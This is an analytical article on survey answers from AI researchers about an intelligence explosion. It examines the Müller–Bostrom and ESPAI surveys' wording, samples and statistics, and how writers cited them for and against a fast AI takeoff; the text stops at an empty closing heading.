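# AI researchers' survey answers on an intelligence explosion and their use in the debate over fast takeoff

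## The idea of an intelligence explosion and the questions the surveys asked

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI improves AI, so that progress becomes far faster. People who think about advanced AI have long disagreed about whether such a loop would follow human-level AI and how fast it would run. Since 2012, two groups of researchers have asked AI experts versions of these questions. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four sets of experts in 2012 and 2013. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

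The typical respondent gave a low probability that AI would far exceed human ability within two years of reaching human level, and a probability of at least 50% that it would do so within thirty. Writers have cited such answers as evidence against a fast takeoff and, later, as evidence for one. How strongly the answers support either view depends first on who gave them and exactly what they were asked.

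### Good's argument and the dispute over speed

The statistician I. J. Good coined the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses the cleverest human in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Vernor Vinge quotes this proviso in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

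This argument does not specify a speed, since Good gave no figure for how long one round of design takes or how much improvement it brings. The process could continue for decades without any abrupt change if each improvement is harder to find than the last, or it could finish very quickly if improvements stay easy to find or get easier.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and the dispute is over its speed. A fast takeoff, or "foom" in slang, is one too quick for society to react to. The best-known advocate of the view that takeoff would be fast is the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) treats the matter as an open problem about the growth rates of "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it already has to improve itself.

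Gradualists expect takeoff to spread over many years. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated this with Yudkowsky at length in 2008, thinks progress comes from many small improvements by many teams that copy and trade with one another, so no single system gets far ahead. The AI researcher Paul Christiano expects somewhat weaker AI to have transformed the economy before the strongest systems arrive. He expects world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. That would still be far faster growth than any on record, so a gradualist of this kind could say yes to a question about a dramatic speed-up.

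In chapter 4 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom classified takeoffs by how long they last. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. He argued that the speed depends on how much effort and skill go into improving the system ("optimization power") and how hard the system is to improve ("recalcitrance"). Optimization power can surge after a "crossover" point, when most of it comes from the AI itself.

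A commenter on *Superintelligence 6*, part of an online reading guide to the book, called this case for a fast takeoff weak. The main grounds for expecting low recalcitrance were existing stocks of hardware and content that a capable system could use. The commenter thought that both had probably been used up already and could help only once anyway. If so, the whole argument depends on an enormous rise in optimization power.

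None of the survey questions has a window as short as the days in Bostrom's definition of a fast takeoff. The shortest is two years, which falls in his moderate class. Yet *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), the write-up of the poll, treats the two-year answers as answers about a fast takeoff. A low answer does limit the probability of a fast takeoff, because anyone who gives a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of human-level AI can give at most a 10% chance of it within days. A high answer would have been much harder to interpret, since it could come from someone who expects a steady climb over twenty months.

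### Who answered

The populations differ a good deal, and so do their sizes.

| Survey | Population | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Müller–Bostrom, PT-AI | 88 participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 |
| Müller–Bostrom, AGI | 111 participants in two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence, December 2012 | 72 |
| Müller–Bostrom, EETN | about 250 members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 |
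| Müller–Bostrom, TOP100 | the 100 living AI authors with the most citations | 29 |
| ESPAI 2016 | authors at the NIPS and ICML conferences of 2015 | 352 |
| ESPAI 2022 | a random half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS (the new name of NIPS) and ICML | 738 |
| ESPAI 2023 | 2022 authors at six leading AI venues | 2,778 |

Müller and Bostrom counted 170 answers from the 549 people they contacted. Slightly fewer than 170 individuals may have answered, because some experts belonged to more than one group and their single response counted once in each.

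The groups had little in common. As Müller and Bostrom describe them, the PT-AI participants were mostly theorists, often critical of large claims about easy progress, and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a lifelong critic of AI, was one of their keynote speakers. The AGI participants mostly did technical work and held that the field should return to building general intelligence. EETN admits only published AI researchers, and the TOP100, the most-cited authors, were senior people, many of them in the United States. The results by group are more informative than a figure for "all respondents", which is weighted heavily toward the AGI group because 72 of the 170 answers came from the AGI conferences and only 29 from the TOP100.

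ESPAI drew on a narrower and far larger pool, people who had recently published at the main machine-learning venues. The first round, reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), went to researchers who had published at two conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. The 2022 round went to only half the researchers from those conferences, because the team shared its list of addresses with another survey. In 2023 the team added the conferences ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI and the journal JMLR. This change could have distorted comparisons between years, but *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 58% of 2023 participants who had published at NeurIPS or ICML held opinions very similar to those of the full sample.

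### Two definitions of human-level AI

Müller and Bostrom, like the ESPAI team, asked respondents to assume that human-level AI will exist and to measure time from its arrival. Sceptics can answer too, since they need only suppose that it will exist some day. The starting point depends on how human-level AI is defined, and it differs between the two definitions, even though both are called "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI).

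Müller and Bostrom defined HLMI as a machine that can do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical person. They wanted a test of behaviour, and they avoided established terms such as "singularity" and "artificial general intelligence", which respondents might have linked with certain groups or opinions. One expert wrote back that they could not tell what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later thought that they should perhaps have explained "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people have.

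ESPAI's definition is much stricter: HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were asked to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider feasibility, not adoption. Grace and colleagues deliberately made the earlier definition more demanding. According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), one reason was that they feared people had taken the old wording to mean a fairly low level of performance.

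Müller and Bostrom's threshold ("most professions, as well as a typical human") is much lower than ESPAI's ("every task, better and more cheaply"). If AI could do most office and factory jobs about as well as the average employee but was poor at original research, the period Müller and Bostrom asked about would have begun, but ESPAI's would not. If AI had completely taken over AI research but still could not perform surgery or wire a house, ESPAI's period would still not have begun, even though an intelligence explosion driven by automated research could already be under way.

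A respondent with that second picture in mind might give a low probability to a dramatic speed-up *after* HLMI because they would expect it to have happened before. The stricter definition also gives respondents a reason to choose a higher probability, because a machine that already beats people at everything is closer to superintelligence. Nobody knows how many respondents reasoned in either way.

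### The wording of the three questions

The superintelligence question is the only one of the three that appears in both series. Müller and Bostrom asked for the probability that, within 2 years and within 30 years of HLMI, there would be machine intelligence that "greatly surpasses the performance of every human in most professions". The body of their paper has "every human", while the copy of the online form in the appendix has "any human", which means the same thing here. Respondents picked a percentage from a menu, in steps of one percentage point.

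ESPAI kept the two time windows but changed the target to "machine intelligence that is vastly better than humans at all professions". AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) gives the question in full. Changing "most" to "all" makes the target harder to reach, but a note in brackets makes it easier by counting machines as "vastly better" if they are either vastly more capable or vastly cheaper. On a literal reading, AI only a little more capable than people would qualify if it were vastly cheaper to run, which is a much weaker condition than Good's machine that leaves human intelligence far behind.

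The speed-up question appears only in ESPAI. Respondents gave the probability that, within 2 and within 30 years of HLMI, "the rate of global technological improvement will dramatically increase" as a result of machine intelligence. The bracketed "e.g. by a factor of ten" is an example and not a threshold, so one respondent may have had a tripling in mind and another a hundredfold rise. The question also leaves open how machine intelligence would cause the increase. A feedback loop would count, but so would a one-time addition of many cheap artificial researchers that never improve their own design.

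Only the argument question describes an intelligence explosion as a mechanism. It attributes the argument to "some people" and states it in two sentences. According to the first, once AI systems "do nearly all research and development", improvements in AI speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This is close to Good's argument, and a reader could accept it while expecting a modest effect. According to the second, over a short period ("less than 5 years"), the feedback loop "could" make technological progress "more than an order of magnitude faster", or more than ten times as fast. Respondents then judged how likely the argument was to be "broadly correct", choosing one of five bands from "quite unlikely (0-20%)" to "quite likely (81-100%)".

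The word "could" makes the answers ambiguous, because respondents with the same view of the future can read it differently. Of two people who both give a tenfold acceleration a one-in-five chance, one may agree that it *could* happen and tick "quite likely", while the other may take the sentence as a forecast and tick "quite unlikely". "Broadly correct" is also ambiguous, since a respondent who expects the loop but thinks it would take eight years has to decide whether the argument is broadly right or plainly wrong.

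The starting point is different too. The five years presumably run from the time when AI does nearly all research and development, which is not the same moment as HLMI. It could come earlier, if manual tasks are the last to be automated, or later, if people go on doing research that machines could do better. Even the survey team has blurred this difference. Under their chart of the answers, Grace and colleagues describe the claim as progress that *becomes* more than ten times faster within five years of HLMI, dropping the word "could" and starting the five years at HLMI.

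Five years is a long time in the takeoff debate. A tenfold acceleration that took four and a half years to build up would fit the argument, and Bostrom would class a takeoff of that length as moderate. Agreeing with the argument therefore means accepting that an intelligence explosion is possible or likely on a scale of years, which does not imply a belief in foom.

### What respondents saw, and how many of them

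The survey team presents all three as questions about an "intelligence explosion", but as far as the record shows, respondents did not see them under that name. The term does not appear in AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*. In the 2022 form, which survives as a print preview of AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), "Intelligence explosion" is the heading of the block of three questions but does not appear in the questions themselves. Other blocks have headings such as "HLMI via jobs - fixed probabilities", which look like labels for the people building the survey. The preview does not show whether respondents saw any of these headings.

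In both years the block opened with the definition of HLMI and went straight to the questions. Researchers who disliked talk of a singularity therefore had no obvious slogan to react against, and respondents were judging two sentences rather than Good or Yudkowsky by name.

Fewer people also answered each question than the headline sample sizes would imply. To keep the survey short, each participant got a random selection of questions, and in 2023 a participant who reached this part got only one of the three. AI Impacts counts 299 answers to the argument question, 298 to the speed-up question and 282 to the superintelligence question. The total is 879, so most of the 2,778 respondents never saw any of them. Three hundred is a respectable sample, but citing "2,778 researchers" for a view on the intelligence explosion argument overstates the number by a factor of about nine.

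In 2016 some participants received more than one of the three questions, so AI Impacts could calculate how closely their answers correlated. In 2023 no participant received more than one, so only the answers of separate random groups can be compared.

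## What the researchers answered and whether the answers are consistent

ESPAI respondents found the argument for an intelligence explosion noticeably more plausible than a quick arrival of its result. Much of the apparent inconsistency disappears once one puts the answers on the same scale and accounts for their different time limits.

### The Müller–Bostrom answers

Across all 170 answers, Müller and Bostrom found a median probability of 10% for superintelligence within two years of HLMI and 75% within thirty. The means were 19% and 62%, because a minority of high answers raised the two-year mean and a minority of low answers lowered the thirty-year mean. Respondents disagreed widely, with standard deviations of 24 and 35 percentage points.

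| Group | Answers | Within 2 years | Within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI (median) | 43 | 10% | 60% |
| AGI (median) | 72 | 15% | 90% |
| EETN (median) | 26 | 5% | 55% |
| TOP100 (median) | 29 | 5% | 50% |
| All (median) | 170 | 10% | 75% |
| All (mean) | 170 | 19% | 62% |

Three of the four groups had thirty-year medians below the overall median of 75%. The AGI group's median was higher, and its members gave 42% of the answers although they were only a fifth of the people Müller and Bostrom contacted.

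One can work out roughly what the total would look like without them. When several groups are pooled, the median of the pool cannot fall outside the range of the groups' own medians. For the other three groups together, the thirty-year median must therefore lie between 50% and 60%, and the two-year median between 5% and 10%. So the AGI group hardly affects the two-year result, but it adds at least 15 points to the thirty-year one. The paper's abstract tells readers that experts expect superintelligence less than thirty years after HLMI. That is a fair description of the AGI group and a poor one of the TOP100, whose median was an even chance. (With 29 answers from the TOP100 and 26 from EETN, a few different respondents could have moved either median by several points.)

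### Three rounds of ESPAI

The latest published ESPAI round is from October 2023. In October 2025, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, wrote in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methodology that she had also run a 2024 round, with results "coming soon". No results from it had appeared by early December 2026.

| Question | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up within 2 years (median) | 20% | 20% | 20% |
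| Dramatic speed-up within 30 years (median) | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Superintelligence within 2 years (median) | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Superintelligence within 30 years (median) | 50% | 60% | 60% |
| Argument broadly correct (median) | about even | about even | about even |
| – quite likely (81–100%) | 12% | 7% | 9% |
| – likely (61–80%) | 17% | 26% | 20% |
| – about even (41–60%) | 21% | 21% | 24% |
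| – unlikely (21–40%) | 24% | 26% | 24% |
| – quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% | 20% | 23% |

These answers barely changed in seven years, while researchers' forecasts of when HLMI would arrive changed a good deal. Grace and colleagues report that the date by which researchers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and it seems to have changed opinions about how near human-level AI is but not about what would follow it.

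Some of this stability may be due to round numbers, though. People asked for a percentage tend to type 10, 20 or 80, and when the median falls on an answer that many people gave, it can stay the same even if quite a few respondents change their minds. On the argument question, the share answering "likely" or "quite likely" went from 29% to 33% and back to 29%, a change small enough to be noise. With the 299 answers of 2023, chance alone can move such a share by about five points either way.

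The medians also don't show how widely respondents disagreed. Grace and colleagues report that in 2016 the middle half of answers ranged from 5% to 50% for a dramatic speed-up within two years, and from 1% to 25% for superintelligence in the same period. At least a quarter of respondents therefore gave the speed-up a chance of 50% or more, and at least a quarter of those asked about superintelligence gave it a chance of 1% or less.

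In every round, a speed-up in technology received a higher probability than superintelligence over both periods, as it should if the answers are consistent. A machine vastly better than people at all professions would be vastly better at research, so anyone who expects superintelligence should also expect a speed-up, but much less capable machines could cause one too. The two survey series also agree fairly well. The TOP100 medians of 5% and 50% are close to the 10% and 50% from ESPAI in 2016, even though Müller and Bostrom set a lower bar for HLMI, which left a larger gap between HLMI and superintelligence.

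*AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) is a newer study that is not part of the series. It covers researchers at frontier labs and people who had published on recursive improvement at a top venue, chosen for the diversity of their perspectives. They were divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible and when it might come.

### What the middle band hides

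"About even" may overstate the typical answer to the argument question. In 2023, 47% of respondents chose one of the two bands below it and 29% chose one of the two above. The median would be about 43% if the answers in the middle band were spread evenly from 41% to 60%, or 50% if most people in that band meant "fifty-fifty".

In the 2016 survey figures published in 2017, the two lower bands add up to exactly 50%, which puts the median on the border between "unlikely" and "about even". AI Impacts later gave the same distribution, from the highest band to the lowest, as 12, 17, 22, 24 and 25%. The two lower bands then add up to 49%, which puts the median just inside "about even".

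In a 2017 Slate Star Codex post on the 2016 survey, the blogger Scott Alexander estimated that about 40% of researchers thought the argument more likely right than wrong. He counted half of the middle band as agreeing. The same method gives about 44% for 2022 and 41% for 2023.

This is a reasonable guess, but the bands cannot confirm it. The share of respondents above 50% in 2023 could be anywhere from 29%, if nobody in the middle band was above 50%, to 53%, if everybody was. The true figure is probably somewhat below Alexander's, because the middle band includes people who think the odds are exactly even. AI Impacts' summary of the 2022 round says that 54% of respondents gave the argument a probability above 40%, which could be misread as a majority believing it.

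Averaging the answers avoids having to choose a cutoff. With every respondent placed at the midpoint of their band, the mean probability is about 43% in 2016, 45% in 2022 and 44% in 2023, so researchers as a group leaned slightly against the argument for an intelligence explosion in all three rounds.

### Alexander's puzzle

Alexander noticed that this result seems hard to reconcile with the two-year medians. By his count, about 40% of researchers thought an intelligence explosion more likely than not, yet the median researcher gave only a 10% chance of superintelligence within two years of HLMI. He wondered whether researchers found the argument for an explosion logically sound but did not expect one to happen, or whether they did not know what "intelligence explosion" means.

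Confusion over the term is unlikely to be the reason, since the question did not contain it. Alexander quoted the label from the paper's table of results.

Alexander's comparison also mixes two kinds of number, because the 40% is a share of people, while the 10% is the median probability that respondents gave. The speed-up question is a closer match than the superintelligence question, since the argument is about the pace of technological progress and not about machines surpassing people in every profession. In 2016, three quarters of respondents gave a dramatic speed-up within two years a probability of 50% or less. The figure to compare with Alexander's 40% is therefore the share who thought a speed-up more likely than not, which was at most 25%.

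A gap remains, most clearly at the bottom of the scale. In every round, at least half of the respondents gave the two-year speed-up a chance of 20% or less, but only 20% to 26% put the argument in the 0–20% band.

The gap can't be explained by different people having answered the two questions. In 2023 nobody got both, but the survey software assigned the questions at random, so, as AI Impacts points out, those who got each question were an unbiased sample of everyone who took part. Two random samples of about 300 will differ by a few points, but not by 25 or more, and certainly not in the same direction in three separate rounds.

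The ambiguous "could" in the argument is a better explanation, since the speed-up question is about what will happen. This is close to Alexander's guess that researchers accepted the reasoning without expecting the event. But it can't be the full explanation, because 23% of respondents in 2023 called the argument "quite unlikely" to be broadly correct, and hardly anyone would have done so if everyone had taken "could" to mean bare possibility. Many respondents must have read the sentence as a forecast or rejected the mechanism. No ESPAI round has asked the question with "will" in place of "could", so the size of the effect is unknown.

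The argument question also supplies a cause, which can make an outcome seem more likely. Other ESPAI answers provide some evidence of this. In 2022 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 10% for the same outcome caused specifically by a human failure to control advanced AI, although the narrower event cannot be more probable. AI Impacts suggested either noise or the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how probable something is by how well it fits a familiar picture. Noise looked plausible with some 150 answers to each question, but it looks much less plausible now that AI Impacts has found the same medians in 2023, from 1,321 and 661 answers. Respondents to the argument question likewise read an explanation of how the acceleration would come about before they judged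 it, while respondents to the speed-up question had to think of one themselves.

The answer format may also have mattered. A researcher who thinks 20% is about right can type that number without much thought, but on the argument question they would have to tick "quite unlikely", which may sound more dismissive than they intend.

### How much the time limits explain

Only the explanation based on time limits allows a rough calculation. The speed-up question allows two years from HLMI, while the argument allows almost five, which need not start at HLMI. If progress continued as before for six years after HLMI and then became ten times faster over the next four, the argument would be broadly correct, and a low answer to the two-year question would also be right. A researcher can therefore give a 20% chance of the speed-up within two years, 80% within thirty, and about 45% that the argument is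 broadly correct, without contradiction.

To see what the medians imply for the years in between, assume that between year 2 and year 30 the event has the same chance of happening in each year in which it has not happened yet. Call this yearly chance *p*. For the speed-up, the probability that it has not happened is 80% after two years and 20% after thirty, so

0.8 × (1 − *p*)²⁸ = 0.2,

which gives a *p* of about 4.8%. After five years the probability that it has happened is 1 − 0.8 × (1 − *p*)³, or about 31%. For superintelligence, the 2022 and 2023 medians of 10% and 60% give 0.9 × (1 − *p*)²⁸ = 0.4, and *p* is about 2.9%.

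| | Yearly chance, years 2 to 30 | Within 5 years of HLMI | Even odds after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic speed-up | 4.8% | 31% | 11.5 years |
| Superintelligence | 2.9% | 17.5% | 22 years |

Moving from two years to five thus raises the speed-up figure from 20% to 31%, which closes about half the gap to the roughly 43% that the median respondent gave the argument.

The five-year figure is probably too low because it assumes a constant chance. A 20% probability within the first two years is equivalent to about 10.6% a year, more than twice the rate for the years that follow. It would be strange for the chance to halve suddenly two years after HLMI. If it stayed at 10.6% until year 5 before dropping, the five-year probability would be 43%, the same as the estimated median for the argument. The exact match is luck, but the longer time limit could in principle account for the whole gap, without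 any effect from the word "could" or from the way the question describes a cause. If instead the speed-up needed a long build-up, and was unlikely in years 3 to 5 but much more likely later, the five-year probability would be barely above 20%, and the wording would have to explain nearly all of the gap.

These calculations treat the two medians as one person's answers. Each respondent to the speed-up question gave both a two-year and a thirty-year answer, but the respondent with the median answer for two years may not have the median answer for thirty. For example, if three researchers answered 5% and 80%, 20% and 30%, and 60% and 90%, their medians would be 20% and 80%, as in ESPAI, although none of them gave that pair. Applying the constant-chance method to each researcher gives five-year probabilities of about 20%, 21% and 66%. The median of those is 21%, ten points lower than the figure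 calculated from the medians. Finding the typical researcher's five-year probability would require doing the calculation for each respondent in the anonymized data, or asking researchers about five years directly.

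## How the answers were cited against a fast takeoff, and later for one

The survey teams were the first to draw conclusions about takeoff from these answers, and their conclusions have changed more than the answers have.

### The survey authors' verdicts

Müller and Bostrom summarized the answers in one sentence under the medians, saying that experts allocate "a low probability for a fast takeoff" but a significant one to superintelligence within thirty years. They relied more on the second estimate, concluding that superintelligence will probably come within decades and may well be bad for humanity, which is reason enough to study its impact now. They also warned that they had set out to "gauge the perception", not to obtain well-founded predictions.

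In their 2017 paper on the first ESPAI round, Grace and colleagues summarized researchers' view of explosive progress after HLMI as "possible but improbable", citing only the two-year medians. The 80% median for a speed-up within thirty years appeared only in a supplementary table, along with the answers to the argument question. The thirty-year median for superintelligence appeared in neither the main text nor that table. The summary is fair if "explosive" means "almost at once", which is roughly how they introduced the idea. But readers of the main text alone would not have learned that researchers thought a dramatic speed-up was likely within thirty years.

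In October 2025 Grace and colleagues printed all the medians in the main text. They wrote that the median participant "did not overall expect an intelligence explosion" but gave the possibility substantial credence. Only one median had changed since 2016, so their conclusion was less firm because they read the answers more fully, not because researchers had changed their minds.

A chart caption in the same paper's appendix has the opposite emphasis. According to the caption, a majority since 2016 have given the accelerating feedback loop an "about even chance" or better. In 2016 that share was 50% or 51%, depending on the version of the figures. The chart's axis also pairs the answers with the wrong percentages, such as "quite likely" with 0–20%.

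### Gradualists and the surveys

The best-known gradualists made their case without citing the survey answer "possible but improbable". Hanson debated Yudkowsky in 2008, four years before Müller and Bostrom sent out their first questionnaire. Christiano's claim that weaker AI would transform the economy before the strongest systems arrive is based on economics and engineering, and doesn't depend on what researchers said in surveys.

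Magnus Vinding's *A Contra AI FOOM Reading List* (2017) collects essays, books and talks that give reasons to doubt a fast takeoff. Vinding kept adding to it until November 2023. It includes work by Hanson, Christiano, the writers Ramez Naam and Brian Tomasik, and the philosopher David Thorstad. It does not list the Müller–Bostrom survey or any round of ESPAI, though some of the listed works may mention these surveys in passing. It does list an essay by Katja Grace and a page by AI Impacts on whether progress would be discontinuous, but for their arguments.

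The computer scientist Oren Etzioni did use a poll against Bostrom in public, but not one of these. According to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, the main American association for AI research sent a single question to 193 of its fellows on his behalf, and 67% expected superintelligence someday but more than 25 years away. Etzioni published the result as evidence that experts did not see superintelligent AI as a threat. But his question was about when superintelligence would arrive, not how fast takeoff would be. Someone who expected human-level AI in 2060 and superintelligence a week later would have given the same answer as someone who expected superintelligence forty years later.

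The case for a gradual takeoff from the ESPAI and Müller–Bostrom answers therefore exists mainly as a line or two in the survey papers, without the intermediate steps. Spelled out, it needs three premises:

1. The answers represent what AI researchers think.
2. What AI researchers think is evidence about how takeoff would go.
3. The answers, as worded, favour a gradual takeoff.

Believers in a fast takeoff have mostly attacked the second, arguing that AI researchers are not experts on takeoff. The surveys contain a good deal of evidence for testing the other two.

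### Whether the answers represent AI researchers

Most of the people invited to take the surveys didn't answer. Müller and Bostrom's overall response rate was 31%, ranging from 65% for the AGI conferences, which they had organized or hosted, to 10% for the Greek association. ESPAI's response rate was 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023. Grace and colleagues cite an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. The ESPAI rates are therefore ordinary for a survey of this kind, but the researchers who didn't answer could still hold different views from those who did.

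Hubert Dreyfus refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire" and told Müller and Bostrom that any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. Their invitation had asked people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile, but it's easy to see why someone with Dreyfus's views would not.

Müller and Bostrom tried to find out how much non-response mattered. They picked 28 non-respondents at random, 11 from the PT-AI group and 17 from the TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to answer. Three replied, and the two from the TOP100 expected HLMI earlier than their group's mean and median. This gives no support to the worry that the majority who had not answered were sceptics, but three replies are too few to settle the matter. Müller and Bostrom compared the late replies only on the date of HLMI and did not report what the three thought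 about the step from HLMI to superintelligence.

The ESPAI team instead compared respondents with non-respondents using public information. In 2016 Grace and colleagues looked up about 400 of each and described the differences as small. Respondents were somewhat more junior, averaging 8.6 years in the field against 11.1 for non-respondents, and about 2,700 citations against 4,500. In 2023 the largest gap was in employment: people who worked in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. That could matter for questions about takeoff, because companies build the most advanced systems. Grace and colleagues checked whether such traits were associated with views on when HLMI would arrive and whether it would be good or bad, and mostly found no significant association. They reported no such check for the three questions on an intelligence explosion.

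Critics thought the 2023 survey was skewed toward alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that AI Impacts had received money from funders linked to effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI catastrophe is common. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the association that had polled its fellows for Etzioni, declined to take part after reading the questions. He objected that several required respondents to assume that HLMI would be built. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, noted that the team had left out the main AI ethics conferences, and she suspected that junior people were more likely to reply. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part but later regretted it because the questions on extinction didn't specify a mechanism.

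Two of these complaints are partly relevant to the takeoff questions. The speed-up and superintelligence questions both begin with the assumption Dietterich disliked, so the results leave out anyone who would not accept it. Van Erven's complaint applies to the speed-up question, which doesn't specify a mechanism, but not to the argument question, which does.

Grace answered critics in October 2025, in the AI Impacts FAQ on the survey's methods. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known what they would be asked. About 15% of those who opened the survey left without answering anything, and 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end. She agreed that people who work on AI safety are probably more likely to take part, but thought they were too few to matter much, because only about 10% of respondents called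 the social impact of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs. She also found that among respondents who had thought about that subject "a little" or "very little", the median probability given for human extinction or something similar was still 5%.

This is a good defence of the extinction answers, which were the critics' main target. Grace did not report the same test for the takeoff questions. It could be done with the public data, but with some 300 answers per question, few would come from people who had barely thought about the subject.

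Response bias would have to be strong to overturn the result. In 2016 a quarter of respondents gave a dramatic speed-up within two years a chance of 50% or more. For the median of everyone invited to be as high as 50%, half of them would have to hold that view, and those people would have to have answered the survey at only a third of the rate of everyone else. None of the traits the team measured made nearly that much difference to response rates. If the critics are right that worried people were overrepresented, the true two-year medians are probably even lower than the survey found, since the idea of a fast takeoff is popular among people who worry about AI catastrophe.

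The high thirty-year medians are less reliable, because missing sceptics like Dreyfus would have pulled them down. But the low two-year figures probably reflect the views of people who publish at the big machine-learning conferences. They are less certain to hold for the AI field as a whole. Grace and colleagues noted that a separate 2017 survey of AI and robotics experts gave very similar dates for HLMI, but that the groups might still differ on other topics.

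### Whether the answers favour a gradual takeoff

The wording of the questions is a bigger problem for the gradualist argument than the sample. Both survey series asked how long superintelligence would take to arrive after HLMI. That interval is the length of takeoff only if takeoff begins at HLMI, which it need not do.

ESPAI's speed-up question covers the two years after machines beat people at every task. An explosion driven by automated AI research could be over before that period begins, so someone who expected that might give a low answer.

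Respondents' other answers suggest that few of them expected an intelligence explosion before HLMI. In 2016 Grace and colleagues also asked when machines could take over particular jobs. Depending on where respondents had studied, the median estimate was 31 to 46 years for surgeons and 80 to 124 years for AI researchers. In the 2023 round, respondents still expected AI researcher to be the last of the four occupations to be automated. Taken at face value, these answers mean that respondents expected machines to take over their own job decades after the surgeon's, so they had little reason to expect an explosion that early.

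The same survey also contains evidence against this reading. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about single tasks as well as whole jobs. Respondents expected AI to be able to run a machine-learning study and write it up for a leading conference before HLMI. But they also expected the automation of AI researchers to come after HLMI, which is impossible on the survey's own definitions, because HLMI covers every task an AI researcher does. It is therefore unclear what order respondents had in mind. If AI research is among the first jobs that machines take over, the two-year answers cover the wrong period, because they count from HLMI.

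Müller and Bostrom asked about superintelligence within two years of HLMI, but that period may start too early. Suppose AI reaches HLMI when it can do most professions as well as a typical person. Four years later it learns to do original AI research, and within another month it far surpasses every human. This would be a fast takeoff, yet a respondent who had foreseen it exactly would have given superintelligence within two years a probability of zero. A low answer therefore sets an upper limit only on the probability of a fast takeoff that begins at HLMI.

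Two years is also a poor dividing line between fast and gradual takeoff. Bostrom's classification counts a two-year takeoff as moderate, and a low probability of takeoff within two years does not imply that it would take many years. Superintelligence three years after HLMI would fall outside the two-year window but still leave governments very little time to respond.

Müller and Bostrom did not define how far a machine must surpass people to "greatly" surpass them, and this ambiguity helps the gradualist's case. Some respondents may have counted a machine that does everything people do at twice the speed, which ordinary hardware improvements might deliver within two years. If so, the median of 10% is more striking, because these respondents doubted that even this modest advance would come that soon.

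The thirty-year answers are the hardest to fit into a gradualist argument because they give an 80% chance of a dramatic speed-up. The question's own example is progress at ten times the present rate, which would fit a century of progress into a decade. Christiano could accept that. But Vinding's list also includes his own "Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion" and an essay by Theodore Modis called "Why the Singularity Cannot Happen". The typical ESPAI respondent disagrees with anyone who holds that growth will never accelerate like this.

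The answers do support the narrower claim that most researchers think it unlikely that AI will go from matching people at everything to vastly surpassing them within two years. That counts against a sudden jump at the human level. It doesn't rule out an explosion that starts earlier or later, or a takeoff of three to ten years. Many gradualists would count an earlier or later explosion as exactly what they deny.

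### The 53% claim

In March 2025, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse cited the 2023 ESPAI on the other side of the debate. In *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?*, an article for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, she wrote that 53% of respondents "thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely".

The 53% figure is the sum of the top three bands in AI Impacts' published results for the argument question. The lowest of the three, "about even chance", runs from 41% to 60%, so Hastings-Woodhouse counted anyone who would have said 41% or 45% as thinking the explosion at least 50% likely. The share who actually thought so could therefore be at most 53%.

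The claim might still be nearly true if most people who ticked "about even chance" meant exactly fifty-fifty. But in that case, adding the middle band to the two below it gives 71% who thought the argument at least as likely to be wrong as right. Anyone who counts the 53% as a majority for an intelligence explosion would also have to count the 71% as a larger majority against it.

Hastings-Woodhouse also treated a judgement about an argument as a forecast of an event. A respondent could find the argument sound and still doubt its premise that AI will ever do nearly all research and development. The speed-up question is about the event itself, but the article mentions neither of its two medians, which appear just below the argument question on the AI Impacts results page.

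In its summary of the 2022 survey, AI Impacts had printed the names of the bands beside the similar total of 54%, so that readers could see what the total included. Hastings-Woodhouse introduced the mistake by replacing those names with "at least 50%".

She used the number to show that scientists take the idea of an intelligence explosion seriously, and the survey supports that well enough, since only 23% of respondents put the argument in the lowest band. She also reported Christiano's view that a slow ramp-up is more likely, and concluded that it "remains unclear" whether an explosion is possible or likely. But other writers can easily repeat the 53% on its own, and without the bands it sounds like a majority forecast, which the survey did not find.

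## Why proponents of fast takeoff gave the answers little weight

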